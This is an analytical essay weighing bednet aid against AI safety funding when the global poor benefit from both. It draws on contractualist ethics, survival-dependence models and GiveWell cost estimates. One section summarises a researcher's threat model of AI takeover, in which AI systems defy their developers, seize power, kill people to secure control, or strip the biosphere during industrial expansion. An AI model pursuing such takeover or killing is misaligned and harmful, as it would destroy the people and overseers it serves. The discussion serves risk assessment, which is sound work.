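# Comparing aid with AI safety work when the global poor stand to gain from both

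## The choice between an aid grant and an AI safety grant

Cause prioritisation means comparing whole fields of charitable work, such as malaria control or the prevention of nuclear war, to find out where a given sum of money would do the most good. It is central to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how best to help others using evidence and argument. Two fields that compete for their money are aid to people in extreme poverty and AI safety, which is research and policy work intended to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm. The usual example of aid is the insecticide-treated bednet, which protects sleeping children from malaria mosquitoes. The harm at issue in AI safety is an AI catastrophe, an event in which AI systems kill all or most people alive at the time.

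An AI catastrophe within the next few decades would kill the people who now need bednets, so they stand to gain from safety work as well as aid. Part of the benefit of a net also depends on avoiding such a catastrophe, which would cut short the decades of life a child gains by surviving malaria. Writers on this choice nonetheless often set today's poor against people not yet born, because a well-known argument for preventing catastrophes appeals to the enormous number of people who may live in future centuries. The overlap in benefits might make safety work the better choice for everyone, including the poor, or only for some people, or it might not settle the choice.

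The comparison uses one example throughout, and every figure in it is an assumption. A donor has $1 million to spend on either an aid grant or a safety grant. The aid grant buys bednets. Averting one death costs $5,000, so the grant averts 200 deaths, and the nets cover 400,000 of the 200 million people who live with the threat of malaria. Those 200 million are the pool, meaning everyone who might get a net before anyone has decided where the nets go. A covered person is someone who will in fact get a net if the donor makes the aid grant. The safety grant funds work against AI catastrophe and lowers each person's risk of dying in such a catastrophe by one in a million. No trial could measure that last figure, but a reader who thinks it is ten times too high or too low can change it and follow the same reasoning.

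### Claims, and whether they add up

A donor who wants only the largest total benefit would multiply each possible benefit by its probability, add up the results for everyone, and choose the grant with the higher sum. The fact that safety work also protects the poor changes a few of the numbers in this calculation but not the method. This overlap matters much more to philosophers who think a donor must be able to justify the choice to each person individually.

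Their basic notion is the claim, which is a person's moral demand for one option. Its strength depends on how much difference the choice makes to that person, so a child who will die without a drug has a much stronger claim to it than a man whose headache it would cure. In a pairwise comparison, the chooser compares one person's claim with one other person's and never adds claims together. The philosopher Emma Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, gives the standard example of a choice between sparing a hundred people a headache and saving one person's life. The chooser compares each headache with the death separately, and the person who would die has the stronger claim every time.

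The rival approach, full aggregation, adds up all the claims on each side, however small. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, uses a case she calls Late Train to show why many people object to this. An unconscious man lies on the track in front of a driverless train. A bystander can pull a lever to stop the train, but this will make all its passengers very late. If lateness adds up, then enough passengers' lateness outweighs the man's life, and the bystander should let the train run over him. Curran thinks that conclusion is wrong however many passengers there are, and she mentions two reasons that philosophers give. Each passenger suffers only their own delay, so nobody suffers the total. And weighing such small harms against a man's death seems disrespectful to him.

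Refusing to add up claims at all is also a problem. In a choice between saving ten people from quadriplegia and one person from death, it seems appropriate to let the ten claims combine against the one. Partial aggregation tries to allow this without letting headaches add up to outweigh a death. It adds up claims only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest competing claim. The view therefore needs a way to decide which harms are relevant, and Curran builds a test for this from the work of the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. Her Sacrifice Test says that a lesser harm is relevant to a greater one only if a person would be permitted to refuse to suffer the lesser harm to spare someone else the greater. Nobody may refuse a headache when accepting it would save a life, so a headache is not relevant to a death.

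When outcomes are uncertain, a chooser can judge claims ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by how those who end up worst off fare in each possible outcome, whoever they turn out to be. Curran illustrates the difference with a case from Norman Daniels. A hospital has five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, nobody knows which, and one dose each would protect them all. Ex ante, Bernard's claim is by far the strongest, because he faces near-certain death while each of the others faces a one-in-five chance of it. Ex post, somebody dies either way, so the claims on each side are equally strong.

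Curran still weights each ex post claim by how much the choice changes the chance that the harm occurs. If a possible death counted at full weight, the tiny chance that a plane on a new flight path will crash on an island and kill an inhabitant would be enough to forbid air travel.

### Ten patients and a hundred million people

Curran applies these ideas to a choice much like the donor's, in a case she calls Catastrophic Risk. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for a procedure for ten patients who have exhausted every other treatment. Without it they will certainly die, and with it they will almost certainly live. Or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people runs a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and Arthur's money would bring that risk down to five in ten million. In expectation the research saves 50 lives, 40 more than the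 treatment. (In expectation means on average over many repetitions of the gamble; no single run of it produces 50 survivors.)

She is arguing against longtermism, the view that in many choices the effects on the far future matter most. She offers the case as a model of any project that gives a vast number of people a tiny improvement in their prospects. But the risk in the case falls within the lifetimes of people now alive, so it is closer to the choice between aid and AI safety than her purpose required.

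Ex ante pairwise comparison favours the ten patients. Each of them goes from certain death to almost certain survival, while each of the 100 million gains at most a tiny increase in their chance of survival. A partial aggregationist could avoid this result only by holding that a tiny risk of death is relevant to a large one, which Curran uses her Sacrifice Test to deny. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a road with poor visibility, and a car he cannot see might kill him if he crosses. Curran thinks nearly everyone would say that he must cross. His tiny risk is therefore not relevant to the child's large one, and the 100 million tiny risks may not be added up against the ten patients.

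Curran reports that some people have different intuitions about more abstract versions of the Harry case, such as entering a low-risk death lottery to save the child. She replies that judgments about everyday situations deserve more trust. A critic could also object that the case compares one small risk with one large one, whereas the dispute is about cases where a hundred million people face the small risk.

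Curran argues that the ex post view also favours saving the ten. Someone who cares that people die, whoever they are, might object that Arthur would be letting 50 people die to save ten. Curran agrees that this would be a fair description if each of the 100 million ran a separate risk, since Arthur could then be confident that about 50 people would owe him their lives. But an AI catastrophe would kill either all 100 million or none of them, and Arthur's research has a five in ten million chance of changing which happens. Ex post there are therefore 100 million claims against death on one side, each discounted by 99.99995 per cent, and ten claims with almost no discount on the other. Pairwise comparison favours the ten. Curran thinks partial aggregation does too, because Arthur cannot tell the ten that he is letting them die to save others when he is almost certain that nobody else would die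 as a result of his saving them.

This second verdict is the more contestable one, and Curran raises the difficulty herself. In her chapter on future people's complaints, she describes a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing a city of ten million, and a single dying patient, Donald, whose treatment would use up the money for making the city safe. By the same reasoning, a government should treat Donald, which she calls a hard bullet to bite. She replies that whole programmes of disaster prevention can reasonably be expected to save somebody over time, even if each separate project cannot, but she denies that most work against catastrophic risk has this feature. Curran ends her 2022 paper without saying which commitment to drop, and suggests that perhaps no moral theory can both support saving the man on the track and permit spending on catastrophic risks.

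She never specifies whether the ten patients live in the country of 100 million. This doesn't matter for her argument, because she is testing whether small claims add up, and ten people in 100 million make no difference to that. But it is the first question for a donor choosing between bednets and AI safety. If the patients do live there, the research lowers their risk too, and a catastrophe could cut short the years they gain from treatment. They would still prefer the treatment, because without it they will die long before most of that risk could reach them. Most people in the bednet pool, however, would survive without a net, so they have much more to lose from an AI catastrophe than the ten dying patients.

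### The case for bednets in three steps

The philosopher Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author apply similar reasoning to actual charities in *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (2023), published by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies how to do good. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets. Contractualism, in the version T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is the theory that an act is wrong when, and because, the agent cannot justify it to others. Scanlon does not let people pool their objections, so his theory requires pairwise comparison. Fischer and his co-author ask what follows for a donor who gives contractualism some credence, without arguing that it is true.

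They begin by asking the donor to imagine moving money from AMF to work against human extinction, then having to justify this to "a desperately poor person" who may die, or whose child may die, as a result. They allow that there may be an adequate answer, but say it would be surprising if it came easily.

The argument starts with harms that are certain. Scanlon imagines that a technician, Jones, is caught on live wires during the World Cup final, and a bystander can free him only by shutting off the broadcast for ten minutes. The bystander should free Jones even though millions of viewers would miss part of the match, because no single viewer has an objection anywhere near as strong as his. Fischer and his co-author infer that a contractualist should prevent a few grave harms before any number of comparatively tiny ones. They allow partial aggregation among claims of nearly equal strength,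 so a contractualist may, for instance, leave Jones on the wires to spare a million people slightly milder shocks.

They then extend the principle from guaranteed harms to risks of harm. Unlike Scanlon, who judges ex post, they take the ex ante view, partly because it makes sense of mass vaccination. Every patient has reason to accept a jab with a very small risk of grave side effects, though somebody will almost certainly suffer them. Suppose Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1 per cent chance each, and a rescuer can remove Amy's risk or theirs but not both. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths on average, while helping Amy would prevent half a death. Fischer and his co-author think that the rescuer should probably help Amy, because her claim outweighs each of the others' in roughly the way Jones's outweighs each viewer's.

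The last step of the argument compares the charities. Giving to AMF resembles drawing names at random in some region. Very many people might benefit, but each gains only a fairly small reduction in risk, since no child who receives a net was otherwise certain to die of malaria. They argue that this gain is still larger than anything a donation against extinction gives to any one person. Each living person gains very little from such a donation, and a possible future person gains even less, because the chance that this particular individual will ever be born is minute. They concede that the result would reverse for people now alive if AI risk were high enough and a donation reduced it enough, but they doubt that most people hold such views.

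In the comments under the Rethink Priorities post, a reader objected to the ex ante view with an example. One missile is certain to kill Bob, who is alone in a field. Another will kill a thousand people in the world's large cities, but nobody knows which thousand. A defender can shoot down only one. On the ex ante view, each city dweller's claim is so weak that the defender should save Bob, which the reader found plainly wrong. Fischer did not claim to have a direct answer, but replied that every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere and that he still considers this one alongside the others. The objection applies to bednets too, because no one can say in advance whose lives they will save.

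### The argument from overlap

Fischer and his co-author notice that work against extinction benefits every living person, but they do not apply this point to the desperately poor person. The overlap argument does. In its strongest informal version, the argument is that she and her child will also die if AI kills everyone, so a donor who pays for safety work is protecting her too, along with whatever aid has given her or will give her. A bed net saves her child from malaria this year, but most of what the child gains is the life that follows. An AI catastrophe would take that life away, and a net does nothing to prevent one. On this argument, the donor has not passed her over for strangers or for the unborn.

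This argument relies on survival dependence, the term used here for the fact that a benefit is wholly or partly lost if its recipient dies of something else. The dependence is not specific to AI. A child whom a net saves from malaria may still die of measles, and the net then does her less good than its distributors hoped.

Online commenters have made this argument briefly. In October 2024, a user called nathanhb, commenting on Toby Tremlett's *Discussion thread* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, described AI safety as the overwhelming cause area within global health itself. Another contributor asked why curing a population's diseases should count as a different kind of work from preventing its murder, given good reason to expect that murder within a decade. In April 2026, a commenter on Dylan Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) wrote that malaria nets look much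 worse if AI is going to kill everybody in a few years anyway.

The argument is attractive because it would answer the objections of Curran and Fischer. On Curran's definition, a person has a claim in a choice only if one option would leave her better off than another. If the safety grant were better for the poor person than the aid grant, she would have no claim to the aid grant. The donor could justify the choice to her in terms of her own interests, without adding up different people's tiny risks, and nobody would be in the position of the man on the track or Jones on his wires.

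But the forum versions don't show that the safety grant is worth more to her than the net. The possibility that AI will kill everyone makes the net worth less, but a benefit can lose a tenth of its value, or half, and still be the larger of the two. The commenters also write as if the catastrophe were both likely and near, and their argument depends heavily on both assumptions.

To test the argument, a donor first has to establish who would gain from both grants, and whether each of them is a covered person or only a member of the pool, because the aid grant offers those two groups very different prospects. The donor then has to work out what each grant is worth to a single recipient once survival dependence has reduced the value of the net. That shows whether the safety grant is better for everyone or only for those whom the nets would miss. The donor also has to account for timing, since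 a net protects now and a catastrophe might come in five years or in fifty, and for the possibility that advanced AI goes well and brings the poor large gains, which some kinds of safety work might delay. The donor can then return to pairwise comparison and set the strongest claim on one side against the strongest on the other.

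## Who would be helped by both grants

The argument from overlap begins with the claim that the global poor stand to gain from safety work as well as aid. This could mean an overlap of persons, in which the same individual gains from both grants. A girl in Mozambique would sleep under a net that the aid grant bought, and the safety grant would lower her own risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. It could also mean an overlap of groups, in which both grants help poor people, but not the same ones. The nets might go to Mozambique while most of the poor people whom safety work protects live in places the nets will never reach. If only the groups overlap, the donor can tell the girl that the safety grant would help people like her, but not that it would help her.

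We can calculate the size of each kind of overlap. In the example, the safety grant lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million, so the expected number of deaths it averts in any group is the group's size divided by a million.

### The poor and the people at risk of malaria

The World Bank defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3.00 a day, in 2021 prices adjusted for what money buys in each country. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1 per cent of humanity, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, the latest year with enough survey data. It projects 9.8 per cent for 2026, which its *Poverty* page gives as 811 million people. The United Nations projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts the world's population at about 8.30 billion in mid-2026.

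Far more people live with some risk of malaria. The World Health Organization estimates in WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) that the disease killed 610,000 people in 2024, or 13.8 for every 100,000 at risk. Dividing one figure by the other gives about 4.4 billion people at risk, slightly more than half the world. (The RBM Partnership to End Malaria, a coalition of organisations that fight the disease, puts the share at nearly half.)

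Most of these people are very unlikely to die of malaria. WHO's African Region has 95 per cent of malaria deaths, and its death rate of 51.9 per 100,000 implies that about 1.1 billion people are at risk there. Malaria kills an average of one in 1,900 of them each year, compared with roughly one in 100,000 of the other 3.3 billion people at risk. The risk also depends heavily on age. Children under five account for three quarters of malaria deaths in the African Region, or about 435,000 a year, which is more than 70 per cent of all malaria deaths worldwide.

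People in extreme poverty and people at risk of malaria are therefore groups that overlap only partly. At least 3.6 billion of those at risk are not extremely poor. The overlap is greater where charities hand out nets, because extreme poverty is increasingly rural, young and African, according to the World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade?*. The example's pool of 200 million is also small compared with the real figures. WHO found that only 47 per cent of people at risk in sub-Saharan Africa slept under a treated net in 2024, so well over 500 million did not.

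The table applies the assumed one-in-a-million reduction to each group.

| Group | People | Share of world population | Expected deaths averted by the safety grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 8.3 billion | 100% | 8,300 |
| At risk of malaria | 4.4 billion | 53% | 4,400 |
| At risk of malaria in WHO's African Region | 1.1 billion | 13% | 1,100 |
| In extreme poverty | 811 million | 10% | 811 |
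| The pool (assumed) | 200 million | 2.4% | 200 |
| Covered persons (assumed) | 400,000 | 0.005% | 0.4 |

With the world's population rounded to 8 billion, the safety grant averts 8,000 deaths in expectation, 200 of them in the pool. The nets also avert 200 deaths in the pool. A donor who cared only about the number of deaths there would be indifferent between the two grants, but the safety grant would also avert 7,800 expected deaths elsewhere.

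This tie depends on the round figures. If the pool were all 1.1 billion people at risk in the African Region, the safety grant would avert 1,100 expected deaths in it and the nets would still avert 200. If the safety grant were ten times less effective than assumed, it would avert only 20 in the original pool. Even when the expected totals match, the nets will save about 200 people, while the safety grant has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 200 million and otherwise saves nobody. Curran's ex post argument relied on this feature of catastrophic risks.

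The last row of the table matters most for the overlap argument. Everyone the nets cover gains from both grants, so the grants do overlap in the individuals they help. But the safety grant averts only 0.4 expected deaths among those people, and the other 199.6 in the pool are among people the nets would miss. Counted in lives, the grants help the same group but almost entirely different people within it.

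Before anyone has decided where the nets will go, each member of the pool has a one-in-500 chance of getting one, so all 200 million stand to gain from both grants. The overlap is then 500 times larger than it is once the recipients are known, but each person's expected gain from the nets is 500 times smaller.

### Births and deaths before the catastrophe

Counting people alive today treats the population as fixed, but it changes quickly in the places where malaria is worst. Mozambique, one of five countries that together have more than half of the world's malaria cases, had 36.2 births and 11.3 deaths per 1,000 people in 2025, according to national statistics in RTP's *Mortalidade infantil recuou em Moçambique enquanto malária afetou 9,4 milhões em 2025*.

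If the whole pool had these rates for twenty years, its population would grow from 200 million to about 327 million, of whom only about 160 million are alive now. This estimate is rough because the death rate is an average for a very young population that would grow older. If the catastrophe were twenty years away, the safety grant would avert about 330 expected deaths in the region, about half of them among people not yet born when the donor paid.

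People not yet born complicate the aid grant too. Malaria kills mainly very young children, so the children at greatest risk will soon be ones who don't exist today. Three years from now, most children under five will have been born after the grant. A child born next year into a house with a net gains from the aid grant, and if the catastrophe would have come during her life, she gains from the safety grant as well. She would then be among the people helped by both grants, but nobody can identify her when the donor decides.

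It is less clear whether safety work would help children who would be born only after the date of the catastrophe. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would prevent them from ever existing. Philosophers dispute whether existing can make someone better off than never existing, so these children may not even have claims. A donor who wants to say that safety work helps the same poor people as aid cannot count them, because the overlap argument was meant to avoid relying on future generations.

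Deaths from other causes also reduce the number of people both grants would help. Target Malaria's *Malaria and rising child mortality put African health at a crossroads* (2025) cites a Goalkeepers report figure of 4.6 million deaths worldwide before age five in 2024. Malaria in Africa caused fewer than one in ten of those deaths. In Mozambique, 61.7 of every 1,000 babies die in their first year, and life expectancy at birth is 56.9 years. A child who gets a net and dies of pneumonia at four has had some years of protection from malaria, but the safety grant has helped her only if the catastrophe would otherwise have come before she died. The later the possible catastrophe, the more people who got nets will have died of other causes before it.

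The 200 people whose lives the nets would save are a special case of this. Like Arthur's ten patients, they will probably die long before any catastrophe if the money goes to safety work, so a slightly better chance of surviving AI would be worth nothing to them. They hardly affect the size of the overlap, since they are only 200 of 400,000 people, but they would lose more than anyone else if the money went to safety work, and they would benefit least from that work.

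### How many people an AI takeover would kill

So far the example has assumed a catastrophe that kills everyone. Much of the worry about AI concerns takeover, in which AI systems that defy their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover would kill about 50 per cent of people now alive, in expectation, and have about a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

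The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate concerns what the AIs would do after they had won. They might expand industry so fast that they boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials, which would kill everyone unless the AIs had some reason to prevent it. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control, so a very weak motive could be enough. An AI might care slightly about humans, or other powerful beings who care might offer it something in return for sparing them. He puts the chance of such a motive at perhaps 85 per cent. Even with one, he sees about a 20 per cent chance that it would not be enough, for instance because the AI is in a great hurry or because several AIs are racing and none can slow down without falling behind. After some further adjustments,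 he arrives at a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

The struggle for power could also kill many people, since mass killing might help AIs to seize or keep control, and failed attempts could cause mass deaths too. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself kills around 25 per cent of people in expectation, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. He expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, because they would have more to fear from human resistance. He also adds an 8 per cent chance of many deaths to allow for AIs that actively want to kill people. Together, these estimates give the 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die, which adds roughly another 25 points and brings the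 expected share of people killed to about half.

A commenter on the post argued that an AI that likes humans a little might still not make a small sacrifice for them, because even a billionth of the resources might be a whole galaxy, and the AI may like what it could do with a galaxy much more. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents doesn't spend 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of caring that leads an agent to make small sacrifices, and that people often show it. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The commenter doubted that AIs trained by reinforcement learning would resemble people in this way. If the commenter is right, the death toll would be much closer to everyone. Nobody can yet observe these motives, so I would treat 50 per cent only as the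 middle of a wide range.

Let *f* be the share of people alive at the time whom a takeover would kill, and let ε be the amount by which the safety grant lowers one person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. If the grant lowers the probability of a takeover by one in a million, then ε is *f* times one in a million. (If a donor's one in a million is already the estimated fall in each person's risk of dying, it already includes *f*.) With *f* at 1, the grant averts 200 expected deaths in the pool. With Greenblatt's 50 per cent it averts 100, and at 25 per cent it averts 50, while the nets still avert 200. For a donor comparing safety work with bednets, whether a takeover would kill 25 per cent of people or 90 per cent changes the value of the safety grant by a factor of 3.6. Greenblatt thinks this difference should matter little to what people do, which may hold for someone deciding whether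 takeover is worth preventing at all.

Survivors would also be harmed. In Greenblatt's scenarios, they would have no power over their future, and in some they would live in shelters on an Earth whose biosphere is gone. In such a world, a surviving child whom a bed net had saved from malaria would still lose much of what made her life worth saving.

Greenblatt does not discuss whether poor or remote people would fare differently, and his 50 per cent is an average over everyone. His causes of death have different implications for them. Industrial expansion that boiled the oceans would kill people in a village in Niger as surely as people in London. An AI that killed people to remove threats to its power would have more reason to attack armies and governments than subsistence farmers. An engineered pandemic might reach remote villages later, but they have few hospitals.

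People who escaped the violence could still die of its effects. International sources supplied about 56 per cent of the world's malaria funding in 2024, according to WHO, and a catastrophe that struck mainly rich countries would cut off much of that money. If the catastrophe killed 25 per cent of the pool and 50 per cent of the world, the safety grant would avert about 4,000 expected deaths worldwide but only 50 in the pool. The donor could then no longer use a single ε for everyone.

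## What each grant is worth to one aid recipient

What the donor's choice means for a girl in Mozambique depends on how much each grant would raise her own chance of staying alive. A count of expected deaths doesn't show this, but a simple model with two threats is enough to work it out.

Let *m* be her risk of dying of malaria and *c* her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, before the donor makes either grant. If the two risks are independent, she survives both with probability (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*). A net lowers her malaria risk by δ, so her chance of surviving both becomes (1 − *m* + δ)(1 − *c*), an increase of δ(1 − *c*). The safety grant instead lowers *c* by ε, which raises it by ε(1 − *m*).

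Fischer and his co-author took an ex ante view in their work for Rethink Priorities. On that view, these two quantities largely determine how strong the recipient's claims are, if survival counts as one and death as zero.

The factor (1 − *c*) represents survival dependence in the overlap argument. If *c* is 10 per cent, a tenth of the children whom nets save from malaria will die in the catastrophe anyway, so a net is worth a tenth less. Survival dependence also reduces the value of the safety grant, through the factor (1 − *m*), because a child who dies of malaria at three gains nothing from work that would have protected her at twenty.

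This second reduction is tiny for most people, but not for some children. GiveWell, a research organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimates in *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) that 8.4 per cent of children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) die before their fifth birthday, and that malaria contributes to about 56 per cent of those deaths. A newborn there therefore has roughly a 4.7 per cent chance of dying before age five with malaria as a contributing cause, which makes safety work worth about a twentieth less to her.

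Health economists have studied this structure as "competing risks". In *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) argue that because "an individual cannot die twice", a programme against one disease gives people more reason to protect themselves against others. They found evidence of this in the United Nations' immunisation programme. In *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) note that evaluators may undervalue programmes such as malaria prevention by looking only at the target disease. Fwu-Ranq Chang later showed that protection against one risk encourages protection against another only under certain conditions, and can otherwise become a substitute for it.

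In the two-threat model the grants are complements, because each protects the life that the other might save. If the donor made both, the girl would gain the two amounts above plus an extra δε. This extra is negligible for single gifts but not for large programmes. Cutting *c* from 10 to 5 per cent, for example, would raise the value of every net by more than 5 per cent. Commenters who use the overlap to argue against nets seldom mention that successful safety work would make nets more valuable.

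The model does not include dates, so the value it assigns to a bed net leaves out the years a child lives before a catastrophe kills her. This favours the overlap argument because it makes survival dependence as strong as possible.

### A covered person

In the example, the nets avert 200 malaria deaths among 400,000 covered people, so δ is 5 in 10,000. If *c* is 10 per cent, then on average 4.5 of every five people saved also escape the catastrophe. The assumed ε is one in a million, so the safety grant saves an average of 0.01 people per 10,000. The net is therefore worth about 450 times as much to a covered person as the safety grant.

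Even if *c* is 90 per cent, the net is worth about 50 times as much to her as the safety grant, and at 99 per cent about five times. Survival dependence alone reverses the order only when (1 − *c*) falls below ε/δ, which is 1 in 500, so *c* must exceed about 99.8 per cent. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that AI will kill everyone may reasonably say that nets have lost nearly all their value. But a covered person who agreed would still choose the net over the safety grant, because a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk would be worth very little to her too.

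The benefit also varies widely by age around the average of 5 in 10,000. Suppose also that 15 per cent of covered people are children under five and that they account for three quarters of the deaths the nets avert, which is their share of malaria deaths in WHO's African Region. The nets then avert 150 deaths among 60,000 young children, a δ of 25 in 10,000, and 50 deaths among the other 340,000 people, a δ of about 1.5 in 10,000. Before any allowance for *c*, the net is worth 2,500 times as much as the safety grant to a young child and about 150 times as much to an older person. The older person would prefer the safety grant only if *c* were above about 99.3 per cent.

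### A member of the pool

Each member of the pool has a one-in-500 chance of getting a net, so her δ is 5 in 10,000 divided by 500, or one in a million, the same as ε.

When δ and ε are equal, the comparison reduces to (1 − *c*) against (1 − *m*), and she gains more from the grant that reduces the larger of her two risks. For most people in the pool, *m* is well under 1 per cent, so the safety grant is worth more even when *c* is modest. If *c* is 10 per cent, the safety grant is worth about 11 per cent more to her than her chance of a net, and if *c* is 50 per cent, it is worth about twice as much.

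Survival dependence can change which grant the recipient prefers only when the two are already close in value. If *c* is 10 per cent, the factor (1 − *c*) reverses the order only if the safety grant is worth between 90 and 100 per cent of what the chance of a net would be worth in a world without AI risk. If ε were half the assumed figure, she would prefer the chance of a net unless *c* exceeded 50 per cent.

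Which grant is worth more also depends on the recipient's age. On the assumptions above, a young child in the pool has a δ of 5 in a million, so the chance of a net is worth more to her than the safety grant unless *c* exceeds 80 per cent. An older person has a δ of about 0.3 in a million, so the safety grant is worth more than three times as much to him even if *c* is close to zero. Almost nobody in the pool has a δ close to the average. An adult who cares more about her small child's survival than her own may well prefer the grant that is worth more to the child.

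### One gift or a whole budget

A second million dollars spent on nets covers another 400,000 people but leaves δ at 5 in 10,000 for the first 400,000. A second million spent on safety lowers everyone's risk by another one in a million. A covered person's gain from safety work therefore grows with spending, and if each million buys as much as the last, it equals her gain from nets at about $500 million, where ε also reaches 5 in 10,000. Survival dependence lowers that figure to $450 million if *c* is 10 per cent and to $50 million if it is 90 per cent.

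$500 million worth of nets would also cover all 200 million people in the pool, so the two calculations would give the same result.

Safety work scales in this way because it is a public good. Protecting one person leaves no less protection for others, and nobody can be excluded for not paying. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) likewise models each person's risk as depending on total spending. A net is mostly a private good. Planning figures for the DRC imply that one net protects about 1.8 people, although a net that kills mosquitoes also helps the neighbours a little. Spending $500 million on nets lowers the risk of death by 5 in 10,000 for 200 million people, at $2.50 each. Spending the same amount on safety work gives the same reduction to 8 billion people, at about six cents each.

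Safety work is a public good, so donors who decide separately may fund too little of it. Suppose 500 donors have $1 million each, enough for each to buy nets for 400,000 people. Each of those people would gain about 450 times as much from a net as from the same $1 million spent on safety work, so a donor who wants to do the most for them buys nets. If all 500 donors do this, the whole pool is covered, and each member gains 4.5 in 10,000 after survival dependence at a *c* of 10 per cent. If all 500 had paid for safety work instead, each member would have gained slightly more, almost 5 in 10,000, and the other 7.8 billion people in the world would have gained as much.

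A single donor can fairly reply that she controls only her own million. Whatever the other 499 donors do, the people she could cover gain far more from her nets than from her share of safety work, and an agreement that doesn't exist can't justify leaving them without nets. Unless she can coordinate with the others, she should compare what her own million would do for each cause.

A single funder who controls the whole $500 million can't give that reply. She could approve the money as one programme or as 500 separate grants, and it would be odd if that choice changed what she could justify to people in the pool. The sensible unit for her to justify is everything she decides on together. Such funders exist. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* reports that GiveWell directed more than $400 million to charitable programmes in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

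These returns would diminish as spending grew, however. If every million dollars removed a one-in-a-million risk, $100 billion would remove a 10 per cent risk completely, but the last part of a risk would probably cost more to remove than the first. Nets have diminishing returns too, because additional money goes to places with less malaria.

### What a million dollars buys in nets

The assumed cost of $5,000 per death averted is close to current estimates. As of December 2023, GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* put the cost at roughly $3,000 to $8,000, depending on the place. In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for nets in the DRC and expects them to avert 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death averted.

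The example's assumption that $1 million of nets protects 400,000 people is a little generous. GiveWell expects to pay about $6 for each additional net, so $1 million would buy some 167,000 nets and protect about 300,000 people. But the average covered person gains more than in the example. The DRC grant should add 46 million nets, enough for roughly 80 million people. Averting 67,000 deaths among them gives a δ of about 8 in 10,000. With *c* at 10 per cent and ε as assumed, the net is then worth about 740 times as much to the recipient as a $1 million safety grant, rather than 450 times.

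These figures apply to a place where malaria is very bad. GiveWell estimates that malaria kills 0.88 per cent of children under five in the DRC each year but only 0.25 per cent in Zambia, so the risk that a net could reduce is less than a third as high in Zambia.

The size of the grant also affects the comparison. GiveWell estimates that without it, 16 of the DRC's 26 provinces would have no mass distribution of nets between 2027 and 2029. About 74 million people live in those provinces, and the grant should reach almost all their households, so very few of them would be in the position of a pool member with a one-in-500 chance. Spending the same $276 million on safety at the assumed rate would lower everyone's risk by 2.8 in 10,000. For a covered person, the net would be worth about three times as much as the safety spending before accounting for survival dependence. The safety spending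 would be worth more if *c* exceeded about two thirds.

GiveWell has estimated how uncertain its figure is. Its central estimate is 16 times its benchmark for cost-effectiveness, and the middle half of its sensitivity analysis runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. Researchers can also check the estimate against what happens. GiveWell compared its predictions with a 2023–24 national survey of the DRC and found that earlier net campaigns had reduced malaria infections and child deaths by about as much as it had predicted, although it hasn't published that analysis.

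GiveWell also corrects for what others would have done without the grant. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional, mainly because the Global Fund, an international health financier, would otherwise have bought some nets. A safety donor should make the same correction for work that governments or AI companies would have funded anyway, and the assumed ε must already include this correction.

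### What a million dollars buys in AI safety

Several economic studies conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Jones notes that during Covid-19, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Across Jones's ten million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP, even with no value placed on future generations. In a third of the simulations, optimal spending is zero because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

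*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without longtermism.

Jones compares safety spending with Americans' own consumption and values each American life at $10 million. At that value per life, a net programme that averts a death for $4,100 produces benefits worth more than two thousand times its cost. Safety spending could therefore be an excellent bargain for the United States and still do far less good per dollar than nets.

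Jones's baseline implies a very high price for safety. He assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 per cent, that money can remove at most half of it, and that a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction, or a quarter of a percentage point. At $85,000 a head, American GDP is about $29 trillion, or 29 million gifts of $1 million, so each gift would lower the risk by one in 12 billion on average. His formula gives the first gifts a somewhat larger effect, about one in 8 billion each.

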